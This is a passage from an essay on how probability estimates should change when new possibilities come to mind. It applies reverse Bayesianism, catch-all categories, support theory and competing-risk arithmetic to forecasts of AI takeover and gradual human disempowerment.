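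That theory is Bayesian updating. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, illustrates it with a guess about a friend's politics. Suppose someone gives a probability of 3/12 to Jan being a liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. She then learns that Jan is not a conservative, so she rules that out and scales up the other two probabilities until they add up to one, which gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Liberal is still one and a half times as likely as centrist.

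Suppose she learns nothing new about Jan but comes across the idea of a leftist, which she had never thought of as a separate position. She has no earlier probability for "Jan is a leftist" to scale up or down, and Bayesian updating only moves belief among the possibilities already on her list.

Under Bayesian updating, the set of live possibilities can only shrink as people learn. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that experience often expands it. Before he sailed, Columbus could consider drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent.

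### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø proposed a rule that runs the calculation about Jan backward, which is why they called it reverse Bayesianism. Someone starts with 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist, and then realizes that Jan could be a conservative. If she decides that this deserves 7/12, she has 5/12 left for the other two. She divides it between them in the old ratio of 3 to 2 and ends up with 3/12 and 2/12. For any two old possibilities A and B, the rule is:

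P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose between bets. Suppose someone puts 10% on sudden takeover and 90% on no catastrophe. Assuming she could collect the money, she should value a ticket that pays $9 after a takeover as much as one that pays $1 if there is no catastrophe, because each is worth 90 cents on average. She then notices that humans could also lose control slowly, in which case neither ticket pays. Karni and Vierø assume that this gives her no reason to prefer one ticket over the other. If she still values them equally, she must still think that avoiding catastrophe is nine times as likely as sudden takeover.

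Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for two kinds of awareness growth, expansion and refinement. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, explains them with a trip to the cinema. Someone expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she adds a new possibility to her list, which is expansion. If it occurs to her that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, she splits the possibilities she already had, which is refinement. Under reverse Bayesianism, refinement leaves the old probabilities unchanged, so a 30% chance of a French thriller might become 20% for an easy one and 10% for a hard one.

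### One starting point, three results

Suppose someone assigns a 10% probability to AI takeover and 90% to no catastrophe, then notices that humans could also lose control slowly. How those probabilities change depends on which outcome, if either, she had counted slow loss of control under.

The slow path may have been outside her list. In that case, "no catastrophe" must have meant something narrower than the words suggest, such as a future in which people stay in charge of AI and prosper. Suppose she now gives the slow path 10%. She divides the remaining 90% between takeover and no catastrophe in the old ratio of 1 to 9, so takeover falls to 9% and no catastrophe to 81%. Her estimate of total risk rises from 10% to 19%.

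She had 10% on takeover, so only 1 of the 10 points she gives the slow path comes from there, and the other 9 add to her total risk estimate. Someone who began with 50% on takeover would take 5 of the 10 points from there, so their total would rise only from 50% to 55%.

Alternatively, she may have used "no catastrophe" to mean everything except a takeover. Her 90% then already included gradual disempowerment, among futures she had counted as safe without looking closely. She now moves part of that 90% into catastrophe. Her takeover estimate stays at 10%, and her total risk rises by the amount she moves. If she moves 10 points, the total becomes 20%.

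She may also have left room for catastrophes she couldn't name. Suppose her original 10% consisted of 6% for takeover and 4% for "some other AI catastrophe." If she decides that the slow path accounts for 3 of those 4 points, her total stays at 10%, because she had already counted that risk.

| | Expansion | Refinement of "no catastrophe" | Refinement of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 10% → 9% | 10% → 10% | 6% → 6% |
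| Slow path | new, 10% | new, 10% | new, 3% |
| Other AI catastrophe | none | none | 4% → 1% |
| No catastrophe | 90% → 81% | 90% → 80% | 90% → 90% |
| **Total risk** | **10% → 19%** | **10% → 20%** | **10% → 10%** |

She could have found the same paper equally convincing in every column. Whether she adds or shifts depends on what the entries on her old list meant, and few people write such a list down.

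### How much the new possibility deserves

Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't determine how much probability the slow path should get. In the expansion, the forecaster's new total is 10% plus nine-tenths of whatever she gives the slow path. If she gives it 5%, her total is 14.5%, and if she gives it 20%, it is 28%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model is "silent about the absolute levels" of the new probabilities. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where anyone's first probabilities come from either. That is a fair defense of the theory, but the forecaster still has to get the number that affects her total most from the arguments about wages, states and resistance.

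*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) includes the catch-all in a formal model. Karni and Vierø's earlier model describes people who always believe their current list is complete, however often they have been wrong. In the newer model, the list includes "none of the above," which has its own probability. They illustrate this with two medicines, one that has been in use for years and a new one that did better in trials but might have side effects nobody has seen yet. A patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one. Her choices would make sense if she gives some probability to outcomes she can't describe and thinks the new medicine is more likely to produce them.

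When someone discovers one of these outcomes, the ratios between the probabilities of the outcomes she could already describe stay the same, but the probability of the catch-all can shrink, stay the same or grow. It can shrink when explorers find an unknown region of the Earth, because fewer remain to be found, and grow after a discovery like the structure of DNA, which answered some questions but gave biologists a sense of how much more they didn't know.

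The forecaster's estimate of total risk depends on which of these reactions she has. Suppose she starts with 6% for takeover and 4% for other catastrophes, then gives gradual disempowerment 3%.

| | Before | Catch-all shrinks | Catch-all stays the same | Catch-all grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 6% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Slow path | not considered | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Other AI catastrophe | 4% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
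| No catastrophe | 90% | 90% | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| **Total risk** | **10%** | **10%** | **12.8%** | **14.7%** |

If she decides the slow path was what she had been missing, her catch-all shrinks and her total stays at 10%. If she instead wonders what else researchers have overlooked, her catch-all may grow, which would raise her total by more than the 3 points she gave the slow path.

The catch-all in Karni and Vierø's model can also include good outcomes, and people may look forward to the unknown as well as fear it. A forecaster might have set aside 5% for "something I haven't thought of" without counting it as a catastrophe. If she then moves 3 of those 5 points to the slow path, her total risk estimate rises from 10% to 13%, even though she had allowed for the unknown.

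Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls make sense. To understand "none of the above," a person would seem to need some idea of the full range of possibilities, and she can't have that if some of them have never occurred to her. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson argues that the case against catch-alls fails, and that standard Bayesian theory can treat awareness growth as refinement. The objection is weaker for AI risk, because a forecaster considering "some other AI catastrophe" knows what outcome would count, even though she doesn't know how it would come about. Steele and Stefánsson also accept that an entry can be more or less abstract. But this debate doesn't settle whether the entry should have held 4% or 14%.

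### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism works in simple cases but deny that rational people must always follow it. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to the two of them simply being warm friends. He was already aware of both of these possibilities, and the ratio of their probabilities has changed for a good reason.

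A refinement can also change the ratio between old possibilities. The person going to the cinema realizes that the dialogue may be easy or hard. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose films with easy dialogue. Because she associates easy dialogue with thrillers, she becomes more confident that tonight's film is a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between two old possibilities should stay the same only if the new possibility has no bearing on which of them is more likely.

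Learning about gradual disempowerment could change a forecaster's estimate of takeover risk by changing how fast she expects AI to progress. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. She puts the risk of takeover at 16% if the jump happens and 4% if progress is gradual, which gives her 10% overall. After considering the argument for gradual disempowerment, she pictures AI taking over jobs and offices one at a time over many years, and raises her probability of gradual progress to 70%. Her estimate of takeover risk falls to 7.6%. If she also expects a slow loss of control in one in seven of the gradual futures, that adds 10 percentage points, and her total risk from takeover and slow loss of control is 17.6%.

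If she had kept the old ratio, takeover would have been 9% and her total 19%. She now thinks no catastrophe is almost 11 times as likely as takeover, up from 9 times. The ratio could also move the other way. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author thought the slow path makes takeover more likely, and a forecaster who agrees would raise her estimate for takeover.

The forecaster should check why she changed her mind about speed. The argument for the slow path assumes that AI replaces people over a long period. A detailed story about a gradual future can make such a future seem more likely without giving any reason to expect it. If that is why she changed her mind, she made a mistake and should raise her estimate for takeover again.

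A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that she first noticed a possibility, without changing the ratios, and then separately changed her mind about speed. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply for their own examples, because nothing new happens in them to cause a second change. The reply works better for someone who reads a long paper and the arguments about it. She may well come across separate evidence about how fast AI is advancing, and she can consider how that evidence alone affects her estimate.

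### Singers, coins and catastrophes

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) raises a more basic problem with two examples. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. It then occurs to her that the flat may have another tenant. It seems reasonable to give the possible new tenant some of the probability she had assigned to the landlord and to Bob, perhaps until each of the three has a third. The chance that the singer is a tenant then rises from a half to two-thirds.

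In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin. An observer believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads and the lion 50% each. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time all the probability for Stonehenge should come from the lion, so heads and tails both stay at 50%.

The two examples have the same form, which is also the form of the question about AI:

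| The singer | The coin | The future of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Heads | No catastrophe |
| Bob | Lion | Sudden takeover |
| Another tenant | Stonehenge | Gradual disempowerment |
| Any tenant | Tails | Any AI catastrophe |

If a forecaster treats the slow path like the other tenant, her estimate of total risk rises. If she treats it like Stonehenge, she moves probability from takeover to the slow path, and her total stays the same. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could give the right answer in both examples, because the probabilities before the discovery were identical.

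The examples differ in where the 50% came from. The person watching the coin had a reason to give tails 50% regardless of the picture on it, but the guest's only reason to think a tenant was singing was her estimate for Bob. A forecaster can likewise ask where her 10% came from. It may have come from a broad judgment, such as that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of failing to cope with machines more capable than itself. Noticing a second way to fail then splits the 10% between the two without raising the total. Or she may have worked through the takeover story step by step, as Carlsmith did for power-seeking AI. Her figure then covers only that story, and the risk from the slow path has to be added to it.

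Many people's estimates probably come from some of each, in proportions they may not remember. Mahtani suggests that surprise can be a clue. A first-time guest in a flat that looks shared would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Mahtani takes this to mean that people can have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. On this view, a forecaster who finds the slow path unsurprising may already have been allowing for it, though she would still have to work out whether she had counted it as dangerous or safe.

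Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two stages. A person first revises her list of possibilities, then extends her probabilities to the new list. For the forecaster, revising the list would include deciding whether "AI catastrophe" and "AI takeover" had meant the same thing or catastrophe had always been the broader category, after which the new probabilities are easy to calculate.

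### Starting again

Pettigrew gave up on finding a single rule after trying to extend six arguments for Bayesian updating to awareness growth. The arguments all support the same rule for learning new facts, but they led to different rules for awareness growth. Some of those rules allowed any new probabilities, and others were implausibly strict.

In his view, the arguments have force only while a person's old beliefs keep their "normative authority," meaning that she still stands by them. Noticing a new possibility can make her see that she set her probabilities with an incomplete picture. She can then ask what she would have believed if she had known about the possibility from the start, and take into account everything she has learned since.

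This can change the ratios even in a refinement. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives liberal, centrist and conservative a third each. She then discovers that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive. Pettigrew thinks she might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, because she would have done so had she known about all four. Her probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from a third to a half, although she has learned nothing about Jan.

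A person can step back from some beliefs and keep the rest. Someone who rethinks Jan's politics doesn't have to rethink how many white rhinos there are. Similarly, a forecaster who realizes that humans could lose control to AI slowly may have to redo her estimates of AI risk, but she has no reason to change her estimate of asteroid risk.

Suppose she settled on 10% years ago, when takeover was the only AI catastrophe she had heard of. She may now decide that, had she known of both risks, she would have given takeover 8% and gradual disempowerment 6%, for a total of 14%. Neither figure follows from the old 10%. Thoughtful people probably do something close to this, and it lets them correct an old estimate they no longer trust. But few people can say reliably what they would have believed years ago. The method also leaves so much freedom that someone who wanted to keep her total at 10%, or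 double it, could usually justify doing so.

### What people do in experiments

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, which shares its main title with Karni and Vierø's paper, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered experiments to test whether people follow the rule. They exposed participants to something new, then checked whether participants still gave the old possibilities the same relative likelihoods. Participants did not depart from the rule systematically. They also didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way of foreseeing it.

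In the version published in an economics journal five years later, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation kept elements of the old one. But when the whole regime might have changed, people eventually dropped their old model and adopted a completely different view of what was uncertain.

Gradual disempowerment could fit either case. A reader might see it as one more way for AI to go wrong in a world that otherwise works as she thought, and keep the old ratios between her probabilities. But if she accepts that institutions have served people largely because they needed people, she has a new explanation for why life has gone fairly well so far, and she might reconsider nearly everything she believed about a future with AI. The experiments give some reason to expect her to revise more than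 one belief.

Experiments in which participants saw an unforeseen event happen are only a rough guide to how people respond to a threat model. Nobody has seen humanity permanently lose its influence, so readers of the 2025 paper had to decide whether to believe an argument. And even if most people keep the same ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, they may be wrong to do so when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones.

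The finding that participants didn't expect unknown events suggests that many people leave no room for possibilities they haven't thought of unless something prompts them to. The researchers who gave a median of 20% to "other" scenarios in the 2020 survey had such a prompt, because the form offered that option. A forecaster who estimates the probability of takeover without a prompt may leave out a catch-all for unknown possibilities. She could then take the slow path's probability only from takeover and the futures she had thought safe.

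### A new name or a new possibility in 2025

Many specialists already knew of something close to gradual disempowerment before the January 2025 paper, so it did not cause awareness growth for them. Bostrom had described slow, irreversible decline in 2002, Christiano had published his account in 2019, and the researchers who filled in the 2020 survey had to consider Part I of that account by name. The new name gave these specialists no reason to change their risk estimates.

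For people who had already considered the slow path, ordinary updating is enough to take account of the paper's new arguments. Suppose a specialist had 8% on takeover, 4% on the slow path and 88% on no catastrophe. She thinks a case for implicit alignment as strong as the paper's is twice as likely to exist if the slow path is going to happen as if it isn't. She therefore doubles the 4% and rescales all three numbers to add up to 100%, which gives about 7.7% for takeover, 7.7% for the slow path and 84.6% for no catastrophe. Her total risk of catastrophe rises from 12% to about 15%. The ratio between takeover and no catastrophe stays the same, as it would if she had added a new possibility, but the slow path was already on her list.

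An argument is an odd kind of evidence because it may contain no fact that the reader didn't already know. Mahtani describes a philosopher who considers three propositions for some time, then sees how they are related and changes her probabilities without any new evidence. Strict Bayesian theory has trouble explaining such a change even when no one has noticed a new possibility. The specialist's factor of two is therefore a judgment about how persuasive the argument is, and another specialist could reasonably choose a factor of one.

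Some people knew of gradual disempowerment before 2025 but thought it was impossible. Ordinary updating can't raise their estimate, because it only scales probabilities, and zero stays at zero. Karni and Vierø treat this case separately from expansion and refinement, as the discovery of a link that people had ruled out. In one of their examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water, and the doctors had no idea that the bowls could be spreading the disease. Once someone gives such a link a positive probability, the rule is the same as for an expansion, and the old possibilities shrink in proportion. If a researcher had 10% on takeover and had ruled out the slow path, then giving the slow path 10% would lower takeover to 9% and raise her total to 19%.

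Others already had a vague worry that AI might go badly in some way they couldn't describe. The paper may have described part of the risk they had already counted, in which case they had little reason to change their total estimate unless the paper also made them worry about what else was missing.

In 2025, gradual disempowerment was most likely to be new to people who knew AI risk only as a story about machines seizing power. If they had based their estimate on that story and left no room for anything else, they had good reason to add most or all of the slow path's probability to their total. Someone who started at 10% and gave the slow path 10% would end at 19% by treating it as an expansion of the possibilities, or at 20% by treating it as a refinement of "no catastrophe", so that choice makes little difference. It matters much more whether the original 10% was an estimate of takeover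 or a broad guess about AI going wrong that they had always pictured as a takeover. With a broad guess, they can accept the whole argument for gradual disempowerment and still be right to stay at 10%.

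## Overlap, double counting and the choice of categories

A forecaster who adds her estimate for gradual disempowerment to her estimate for sudden takeover assumes that no future contains both. If some futures do, she counts them twice. For two events S and G, the correct total subtracts whatever they share:

P(S or G) = P(S) + P(G) − P(S and G)

Under a strict definition, gradual disempowerment excludes any seizure of power, so the two risks don't overlap and a forecaster can add their probabilities. But people who publish estimates rarely define their terms that strictly, and figures from different sources may well cover some of the same futures.

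In 2023, Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22% and the chance of most people dying within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. He also published the overlap, an 11% chance of both, so the chance of at least one is 31% rather than the 42% reached by adding the two estimates. Without the overlap, a reader could have known only that the answer lay between 22%, if most people died only in takeovers, and 42%, if the two never happened together.

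### How one future ends up in two estimates

A gradual loss of influence can end in a takeover, as Christiano expected in 2019. Suppose a forecaster puts 15% on takeover and 10% on people gradually losing their influence to AI. If she thinks 60% of those gradual losses would end in takeover, both figures include the same 6 percentage points, and her total is 19% instead of 25%.

A takeover can also come first and lead to a slow extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die as a result, and the chance of complete extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. Most of that 25% comes from industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. People die in much the same way in Critch's slow scenario, although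 nobody has seized power there.

This makes it easy to count the same deaths twice. Greenblatt attributes 15 of his 25 points to industrial expansion, so someone who accepts his figures and gives takeover a 20% chance should put 3% on extinction by that route. If they also assigned 6% to "machine industry slowly makes the Earth unlivable" without asking who was in charge at the time, up to 3 of those 6 points could be counted twice.

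Greenblatt avoids some of this overlap by defining takeover to exclude cases in which AI systems gain power by paying people or trading with them, as long as the systems largely keep their side of the deals. He wouldn't call it a takeover if automated companies gradually bought everything people owned through honest purchases.

A forecaster can also count one path twice because it appears under two descriptions. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* has an entry for harmful AI agents that take control of the future, either by immediately carrying out a plan to destroy humanity or by accumulating social and economic power. A separate entry covers destructive competition that AI makes more intense. Critch's production web fits under both, since competition drives its automated companies to accumulate economic power. If the forecaster gave the production web 5% under each entry and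 added the two, she would count a 5% risk as 10%.

### Whichever catastrophe comes first

Statisticians call two events competing risks if one can prevent the other. Someone who dies of a heart attack can't die of cancer. If doctors get better at preventing heart attacks, more people will eventually die of cancer, even though cancer is no more dangerous than before.

AI catastrophes compete in the same way. If an AI takeover kills everyone in 2030, gradual disempowerment cannot happen in the 2040s. Gradual disempowerment therefore has one probability across all futures and another across only those in which no takeover has happened first.

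In 2024, Critch put 35% on extinction after an early loss of control and "an additional 50%" on slow extinction, which leaves a 15% chance that humanity survives. The 50% is the overall chance of slow extinction. There is a 65% chance that people avoid the early loss of control, and in that case the chance of slow extinction rises to 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

A reader who missed the word "additional" might take 50% to be the chance of slow extinction in futures that avoid the early danger. Slow extinction would then account for half of the remaining 65%, or 32.5% of all futures.

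| | Critch's meaning | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after an early loss of control | 35% | 35% |
| Slow extinction | 50% | 32.5% |
| **Total** | **85%** | **67.5%** |
| Slow extinction, if people avoid the early loss of control | 77% | 50% |

Someone who treated the two risks as independent would also get 67.5%, because they would subtract 35% of 50%, or 17.5 points, from the sum of the two.

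If researchers found a reliable way to keep control of the first AGI systems, they would prevent early extinction in 35 of every 100 futures on Critch's estimate, but those 35 would still face the slow path. If they resembled the other 65, about 27 of them would end in extinction anyway, and Critch's total would fall only from 85% to 77%. Preventing slow extinction would reduce the total by the full 50 points, because in his account that danger comes later. For anyone who accepts his numbers, this is a strong argument for working on the slow path. The argument is weaker if a world competent enough to control its first AGI systems would also be better than average at managing its economy.

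Competing risks can also make it look as if someone has changed their mind about the slow path when they haven't. If good news about alignment led Critch to lower his 35% estimate to 15%, and he kept his 77% for the remaining futures, his figure for slow extinction would rise from 50% to about 65%, even though he had found no new reason to fear it.

Between May 2023 and October 2024, Critch's estimate for slow extinction stayed at about 50%, while his estimate for the sudden path rose from 15–25% to 35%. Slow extinction's share of the futures that avoid the sudden path therefore rose from 59–67% to 77%. Taken literally, this means he had become more pessimistic about the slow path, even though his 50% estimate hadn't changed. But he had also redrawn his categories and shortened the period they covered, so the change may not reflect a new opinion.

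### Extinct, powerless or short of what was possible

Even a forecaster who has removed every overlap can report several different totals, depending on which outcome she counts. Here is one set of made-up estimates:

| Future | Probability | Extinction | Extinction or permanent loss of control to AI | Any permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, everyone dies | 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
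| AI takeover, some people live | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment, people die out | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment, people live on | 6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent human dictatorship | 5% | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **25%** | **5%** | **20%** | **25%** |

She could honestly report 5%, 20% or 25%. Gradual disempowerment contributes 2 points to the 5% and 8 points to each of the larger figures. If she switched from reporting her risk of extinction to reporting her risk of any loss of control after reading about gradual disempowerment, her published figure would rise from 5% to 20%, even though her expectations hadn't changed.

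People who agree on the probability of AI takeover can still give very different probabilities of extinction. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He thinks that would often be enough, because sparing people would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use. A reader who found this reasoning sensible still couldn't give more than a 10% to 15% chance that such systems would care even slightly.

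Lists of published estimates usually don't show these differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but it lists only one figure or range per person. It puts Christiano at 46%, close to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at 50%. Christiano's 46% includes wars and dystopias that people bring on themselves. His estimate for AI takeover is 22%, which would have put him next to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is listed at 20%.

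### What AI researchers were estimating in 2023

The largest survey on the subject combines two outcomes in one question, which concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report on surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023, the second of which had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, gives the full results for three wordings, of which each respondent saw only one.

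| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A permanent, severe loss of influence through slow replacement fits this wording, so a researcher could have included it in 2023, more than a year before the idea got its present name. That researcher would then have had no reason to add anything in 2025. Someone who skimmed the question and thought only of extinction would have left it out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar mistake in citing the 14.4% as an estimate of extinction risk.

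Some evidence suggests that respondents had slow paths in mind. AI Impacts also asked them how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. In one, near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless, and in another, AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in making decisions. Both ranked near the bottom, far below deepfakes and other false information, but more than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought the outcomes were, since people may be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

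The median probability in the second row of the table is twice the one in the first. It should not be higher, because a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result "weirdly more" and suggested that it might only reflect different people answering each question, with the median close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

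That explanation became less convincing a year later, when a much larger sample produced the same medians. The means in 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points. With this many respondents and this much variation among them, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A likelier explanation is that a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, although some respondents may also have thought the two questions were about different things.

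Even people who know the survey well can lose track of which outcome respondents were asked about. Grace described one result as "x-risk" from failing to control AI and the other as "human extinction" from AI in general. A commenter pointed out that the survey used the same phrase for both. Before checking the wording, the commenter had thought the gap between the two results was unsurprising, because existential risk is a broader category than extinction.

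Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic criticism, that framing questions this way influences the answers. It probably does, but who answers may matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%. The paper lists several likely reasons why these figures were higher than the researchers' 5% median: the audience had chosen to attend, the two groups differed in other ways, the wording and answer format had changed, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

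### What people do with a list

Psychologists have studied how estimates change when a list of possibilities is rearranged. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The complete version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems." Participants estimated the share of failures each branch would cause, and gave "all other problems" 7.8% on average.

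Another group saw a version of the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39% between them and "all other problems" about 8%, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%. They gave it 14%, and most of the missing probability went to the branches they could still see. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important.

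A forecaster who has heard only of AI takeover is in much the same position as the second group. Even if her list includes "some other AI catastrophe", she will probably assign it too low a probability, because nothing reminds her of what that category covers.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis A, as opposed to an alternative B, depends on how much support s each description receives:

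P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People judge a death more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler call splitting a category this way "unpacking". In one of their experiments, students put the probability that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged the parts separately, they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, a total of 73%.

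The students may have taken the extra detail as a hint that those causes were important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, and used the final digit of the person's own phone number as that number. The digit gave no hint about how common that number of children was, but the average estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%.

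The same arithmetic can raise an estimate of AI risk. If someone gives "an AI catastrophe" 1 unit of support and "no AI catastrophe" 9, her estimate is 10%. If she then thinks of the catastrophe as "a sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment or something else" and its support grows to 1.6, her estimate becomes 1.6/10.6, or about 15%, even if she has learned nothing about how likely these outcomes are.

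Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. She could also list the ways things might go well: governments regulate AI in time, aligned systems warn people of the danger, progress slows down, or voters insist on staying in charge. If this also multiplied the support for "no AI catastrophe" by 1.6, she would be back at 10%. Few people do this, since researchers write far more threat models than detailed accounts of how people avoid the threats.

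The number of entries on a list also affects the probability people give each one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's estimates lean toward an even split among whichever possibilities they are asked about. They suspected that people typically start by giving every entry the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, but experts in decision analysis also showed it.

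Suppose someone thinks, on reflection, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. When she assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes, however, she starts from an even split and moves only four-fifths of the way to that opinion. If the list is catastrophe and no catastrophe, she starts at 50% for catastrophe and ends at 18%. If it is takeover, gradual disempowerment and no catastrophe, she starts at 67% for the two catastrophes combined and ends at about 21%, roughly 3 points higher than with the shorter list.

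*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* later described a preregistered replication of experiments on a related finding, that wording alone can suggest how many possibilities there are. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. The effect reappeared in most of the experiments but was weaker than in the original, and one experiment and part of another gave no consistent support. The bias is probably real, but it may be too small to explain a big change in someone's estimate.

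Two surveys of AI risk fit the pattern. AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." An even split would give the worst outcome 20%, and its mean was 9%. The separate question about extinction or disempowerment has only two possible answers, so an even split would give 50%, and the mean was 16.2%. The median was 5% for both questions, so the bias can't have affected everyone much. Some respondents may not have thought of disempowerment as extremely bad, which could also explain some of the gap between the means.

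In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, three of the six options involved misaligned AI. An even split would give those three a combined 50%, which is what the median respondent gave them. This may be a coincidence. Respondents did not divide their probability evenly, since 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less. But if the form had offered misaligned AI as a single option beside war, misuse and "other," an even split would have given it 25%, and the median might well have been lower.

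### Too high afterward or too low before

These experiments show that naming a path can raise a total without any new evidence. But people neglect whatever isn't on the list, so the results are just as consistent with the earlier estimates having been too low as with the later ones being too high. They therefore don't imply that people who raised their estimates after reading about gradual disempowerment should lower them again.

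Causes of death are a good test because the true figures are available. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes. Unpacking natural causes raised the students' estimate from 58% to 73%, which was more accurate. Students gave unnatural causes 32% as a single category but 53% when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, which was even further from the true figure of under 10%.

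There are no true figures for AI catastrophes, so a forecaster has to look at how she made her earlier estimate. If it covered only takeover, it was probably too low, like the answers from people who saw the incomplete diagram. If it was a broad judgment about AI going wrong, a longer list of scenarios is a poor reason to abandon it.

If a forecaster's estimate included a catch-all category, it can be hard to tell whether her total has risen. One commenter on Christiano's 2023 estimates put 31% on doom, 36% on things being fine, and 33% on futures that fit none of the commenter's categories. The total risk could be anywhere from 31% to 64%, depending on how many of those unclassified futures would be catastrophes. If the commenter later gave gradual disempowerment 10% and took all of it from the unclassified futures, the figure for doom would rise from 31% to 41%. But the total risk would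 have risen only if the commenter had not already expected all of those reclassified futures to turn out badly.

A forecaster can check how much her total depends on the form of the question by estimating it twice, first as a single number for all AI catastrophes and then path by path, with an equally detailed list of ways to avoid them. If she gets 10% and then 18%, the gap is a rough measure of that dependence, but she would need some other reason to prefer one answer to the other.

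### Sorting futures by the first irreversible event

To avoid double counting, a forecaster can sort futures by the first event that people could not undo, even if most of them wanted to. Each future then belongs to only one category, whatever happens later. The forecaster also needs a deadline, because otherwise the last category, in which no such event happens, would have to cover all of time.

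| Entry | First irreversible event |
|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI systems seize power from people |
| Human takeover | A person or small group uses AI to seize power permanently |
| Gradual disempowerment | People become unable to regain their influence, though nobody has seized power |
| Other AI catastrophe | AI helps cause some other permanent disaster, such as an engineered plague that kills everyone |
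| None | No such event happens by 2100 |

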